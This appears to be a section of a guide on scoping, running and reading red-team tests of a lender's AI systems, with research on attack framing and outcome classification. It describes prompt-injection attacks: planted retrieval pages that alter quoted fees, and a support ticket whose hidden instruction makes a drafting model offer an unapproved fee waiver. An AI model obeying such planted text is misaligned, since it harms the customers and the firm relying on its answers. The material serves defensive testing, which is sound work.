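Anything the page doesn't list is out of scope until both sides add it in writing, with a date. The minimum-coverage entry follows OWASP AI Exchange's advice to define coverage before a test begins. Without that entry, testers who ran out of time could drop whatever was hardest, and the lender would have no agreed standard to cite in objecting.

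### How the wording of instructions changes the results

The lender attaches the testers' instructions because their wording can affect what an attack finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 were automated. The instructions given to attackers ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some named one risk and listed its subcategories, while others just asked for bad behaviour. Several published accounts didn't include the instructions.

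Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a language model rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail. For bodily harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest asked for instructions for making a particular poison.

This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each set, and an automated method refined them against five open-weight models. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored the replies on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

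| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the risk | Broad 18.3%; intermediate 16.1%; narrow 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%; medium 14.9%; long 19.2% |
| Examples of attacks or harm | With 21.7%; without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%; without 18.7% |

The averages for level of detail combine different patterns. As the instructions became narrower, the attack success rate fell steadily for autonomy (19.2% to 15.3%) and physical harm (14.6% to 12.5%). For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks that sought physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions and about 5% with either narrower version. Feffer and colleagues think the explicit requests triggered more refusals.

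The kind of harm affected the odds of a successful attack almost as much as the choice of target model did. In the study's statistical model, changing the kind of harm typically changed those odds by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model typically changed them by a factor of 1.31. The main patterns also held when a proprietary frontier model wrote the attacks or received them.

The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence. The researchers set the kind of harm and level of detail, but whether a text had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original documents it came from. The 7.3-percentage-point gap for examples therefore comes from comparing a handful of documents that also differed in other ways. Length has a similar problem, because the researchers measured it after the rewriting.

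For the lender, the study supports keeping the exact instructions with the results and comparing success rates only between tests that used the same instructions. It also supports trying both broad and narrow instructions when software writes the attacks. Of the ten attacks on System B, eight could target a specific result, such as a false repayment fee of £900, and two could target any false statement about prices.

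The study doesn't show how to word a whole scope. It involved no human testers and measured harmful text from generative models, so the lender can't learn from it whether a longer scope would help someone get a payment past System A or break into the model registry. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean a better test, since 100 successes may all expose the same weakness.

A client should also keep its definitions of failure, even though attacks succeeded less often when the instructions contained them. The lender needs them to judge the results. If it suspects that they make the attack software too cautious, it can leave them out of the software's instructions and still use them for scoring.

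### What client and testers owe each other

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams should adopt the mutual duties that cybersecurity teams and their clients already accept. The client defines the scope, the attackers that matter most and the evidence it wants. The testers follow those priorities, but they also use their experience to advise the client during drafting. If the lender asked only for hostile prompts in System B's chat window, a competent firm should object before signing the contract.

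The testers and the client also share the work of reporting. The testers demonstrate the weakness and make a fair case for its severity, and the client works with them on a remedy. Labelling every finding "critical" makes it harder for the lender to decide what to fix first. A client that rejects every finding without a stolen password will miss attacks that work through the model's behaviour.

The parties should also decide who will tell other affected companies about any flaw the testers find. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models with the same one, which better coordination might have prevented. If the lender's testers find a flaw in the model behind System B, the provider's other customers may have it too. The scope should name the person who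 reports it, let the testers ask about progress and say when they may publish.

Some AI flaws have no known complete fix. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating such a flaw as a class, and each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. A single entry called "prompt injection" could stay open for years. If the report instead lists a specific attack, such as a planted page that changes a quoted fee, the lender can require a check of every fee against its price list and then retest the attack.

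These recommendations come from a position paper, and Sinha and colleagues don't measure whether tests that follow them find more flaws. But writing down the duties takes little effort, and disputes over who should have reported a flaw are much harder to settle after somebody has exploited it.

### Sorting the results into five outcomes

When the test ends, the lender can sort its results into the five outcomes that Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose.

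| Outcome | Meaning | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A feasible attack violates an objective, often enough to support the claim | A disguised payment on a stolen card passes System A from an ordinary account |
| Conditional penetration | The attack violates an objective only with particular settings, permissions or circumstances | A planted page changes a quoted fee only if the editor can choose its author label |
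| Behavioural susceptibility | An attacker changes the system's behaviour but violates no objective | System B writes a rude poem on request |
| Non-security failure | The system goes wrong without a feasible attack | System B misquotes a fee in answer to an ordinary question |
| No observed penetration | The attacks that testers tried did not violate an objective | None of 299 runs of one attack produces a false rate |

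Some results are harder to classify. Suppose one of the attacks on System C is a ticket with a hidden instruction for the model to waive a late fee. The draft offers the waiver in 60 of 299 direct runs, or about 20%. The testers then submit 30 of these tickets to the live system. Six drafts contain the offer, and staff delete it from all six.

Under the lender's objective, this is behavioural susceptibility, because no customer received a waiver. If the lender had written "no draft may offer an unapproved waiver", the same evidence would count as a confirmed penetration. Either objective is reasonable, but the lender has to choose one before the test, because afterwards a manager who wanted a clean report could argue for the first and a tester who wanted an impressive finding could argue for the second.

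The milder label could also give the lender too much confidence in its staff. Staff caught all six drafts, but at 95% confidence they could still miss as many as 39% of such drafts. If they missed 10%, the attack would work on about 2% of tickets, and an attacker who sent 50 tickets would have a 64% chance of getting at least one waiver. Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat human review as a control that can fail, especially when the reviewer lacks time or independent evidence.

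The testers should therefore report both rates, 20% of drafts and none of the six replies, and use more of their 300 attack tickets. Using all 300 would give staff about 60 altered drafts to review. If staff caught every one, the lender could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of altered drafts.

Another tester might call the result conditional penetration, with a tired member of staff as the condition. The definition covers settings, permissions and environmental assumptions, so it could include staff tiredness, but nobody in this test saw a tired employee send the waiver. The proposal is a conceptual framework with one worked example, so there is no evidence yet that two testers would sort the same results in the same way. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list how much evidence is needed and how to score severity as open problems.

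How urgently the lender should act depends on more than the outcome. OWASP AI Exchange treats a prompt-injection test as failed if the client can't accept the harm, given how likely an attacker is to present the input. It advises clients to assume attackers already know the attack, and not to dismiss a severe outcome because it was rare in testing. The client can take a fast response into account. If an alert let staff cancel a false fee offer before the customer relied on it, the lender might accept a risk it would otherwise have to fix.

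### Reading the finished report

A manager who took no part in the test can check the report against the scope in seven steps.

1. **Match each finding to the scope.** The manager looks for the asset, attacker and permission that cover it. A flaw in the insurance partner's server may be real, but the lender also needs to know why a tester was there.
2. **List what the testers didn't test.** The manager goes through the included assets and permitted attacks and marks any without a result. The list should also contain the exclusions, such as the partner's file feed. If the testers missed the minimum coverage, the lender can ask them to finish.
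3. **Check versions and settings.** OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with production's model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration. The lender used four versions of System A during the test, so "System A resisted the attack" is incomplete without a date or version number.
4. **Check the attempt counts.** The manager needs the number of valid attempts as well as the number planned. If 100 of the 299 runs timed out and the other 199 failed, the highest success rate compatible with the result rises from about 1% to 1.5%.
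5. **Look for a comparison without an attack.** If System B misquotes a fee in 12 of 299 ordinary runs and 15 of 299 runs with a planted page, the testers haven't shown that the page made a difference.
6. **Follow the evidence to the consequence.** For each finding, the report should connect what the attacker could do to the system's behaviour, the violated objective and a remedy. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the model was fooled" as too vague.
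7. **Confirm that the test data has gone.** The manager asks for the searches from before and after deletion, the testers' signed list and the name of the engineer who will keep checking until day 111.

A report can pass some of these checks and still mislead its reader because the scope was wrong. Three common errors leave recognisable signs.

| Error in the scope | Sign in the report | Question to ask |
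|---|---|---|
| The lender described System B as a plain chatbot | All 2,990 attempts went through the chat window, and no result names a retrieved passage | Which pages did you plant, and did the search return them? |
| The lender banned data poisoning but made no rule for ordinary test records | The testers state that they poisoned nothing, but nobody searched the training files | Where are the payments from your evasion tests now? |
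| The lender listed the vector store as "in scope" without separate permissions | The findings cover software updates and passwords, but no tester searched as a customer | Which passages could each type of user retrieve? |

Every statement in such a report could be accurate, so an error in the scope is easiest to spot in the list of untested areas. The manager should draw up that list from the asset table as well as the testers' account, because a tester who never heard about the document store can't list it as untested.

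### When a result goes out of date

Test results describe the system as it was when it was tested. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that they can become out of date after a change to the model, the retrieved documents or the surrounding workflow. A change rarely invalidates every result, so the lender can decide in advance which tests to run after each kind of change.

| Change | Results that no longer apply | What to repeat |
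|---|---|---|
| System A retrains | Whether particular payments pass | Saved attack payments, on every new version |
| The provider replaces System B's model | Success rates for prompt injection | All ten attacks, with new wording as well as old |
| The content team adds a document source | Claims about who can plant text and what customers can retrieve | Planting and permission tests for that source |
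| Engineers replace the embedding model | Whether a search returns the planted pages | Retrieval tests with the same pages |
| System B gains a tool | Judgements about how much harm an attack could do | Forged calls to the tool, then attacks through the model |
| The lender lets System C send replies without review | Any result that relied on staff to catch a bad draft | The full route from ticket to customer |

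The lender can't hire testers for all 52 of System A's weekly versions in a year. Its engineers can instead save 200 payments from the test, including some that nearly passed, and score them with each new model before release. They must keep those payments out of the training data, or System A may learn to stop those 200 and remain open to similar ones. Even a perfect score shows only that old attacks no longer work, so the lender still needs periodic tests with new attacks.

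A new model from System B's provider could make an attack more or less likely to succeed. In the prompt-injection contest, far fewer of the replayed attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro than on its predecessor, but the lender can't assume that every upgrade will reduce the success rate. The direct searches of the vector store didn't involve the model, so their results remain valid as long as the documents, accounts and permission rules stay the same.

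Attackers also learn new methods, so a result can become outdated even if the lender changes nothing. OWASP AI Exchange advises clients to rerun prompt-injection tests regularly, at least before each deployment, and to review the choice of attacks each time. It suggests that testers keep attacks whose harm the client would accept, in case the client's circumstances or risk appetite change. The rude poem from System B is an example, since it might matter more if the lender began to publish System B's answers on its website.

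Repairs also need a retest. Allahbakhsh and colleagues caution that blocking one malicious phrase may leave the underlying weakness in place. If the lender stops System C from acting on "waive the late fee", the testers should also try a ticket that claims a manager has already cancelled the charge.
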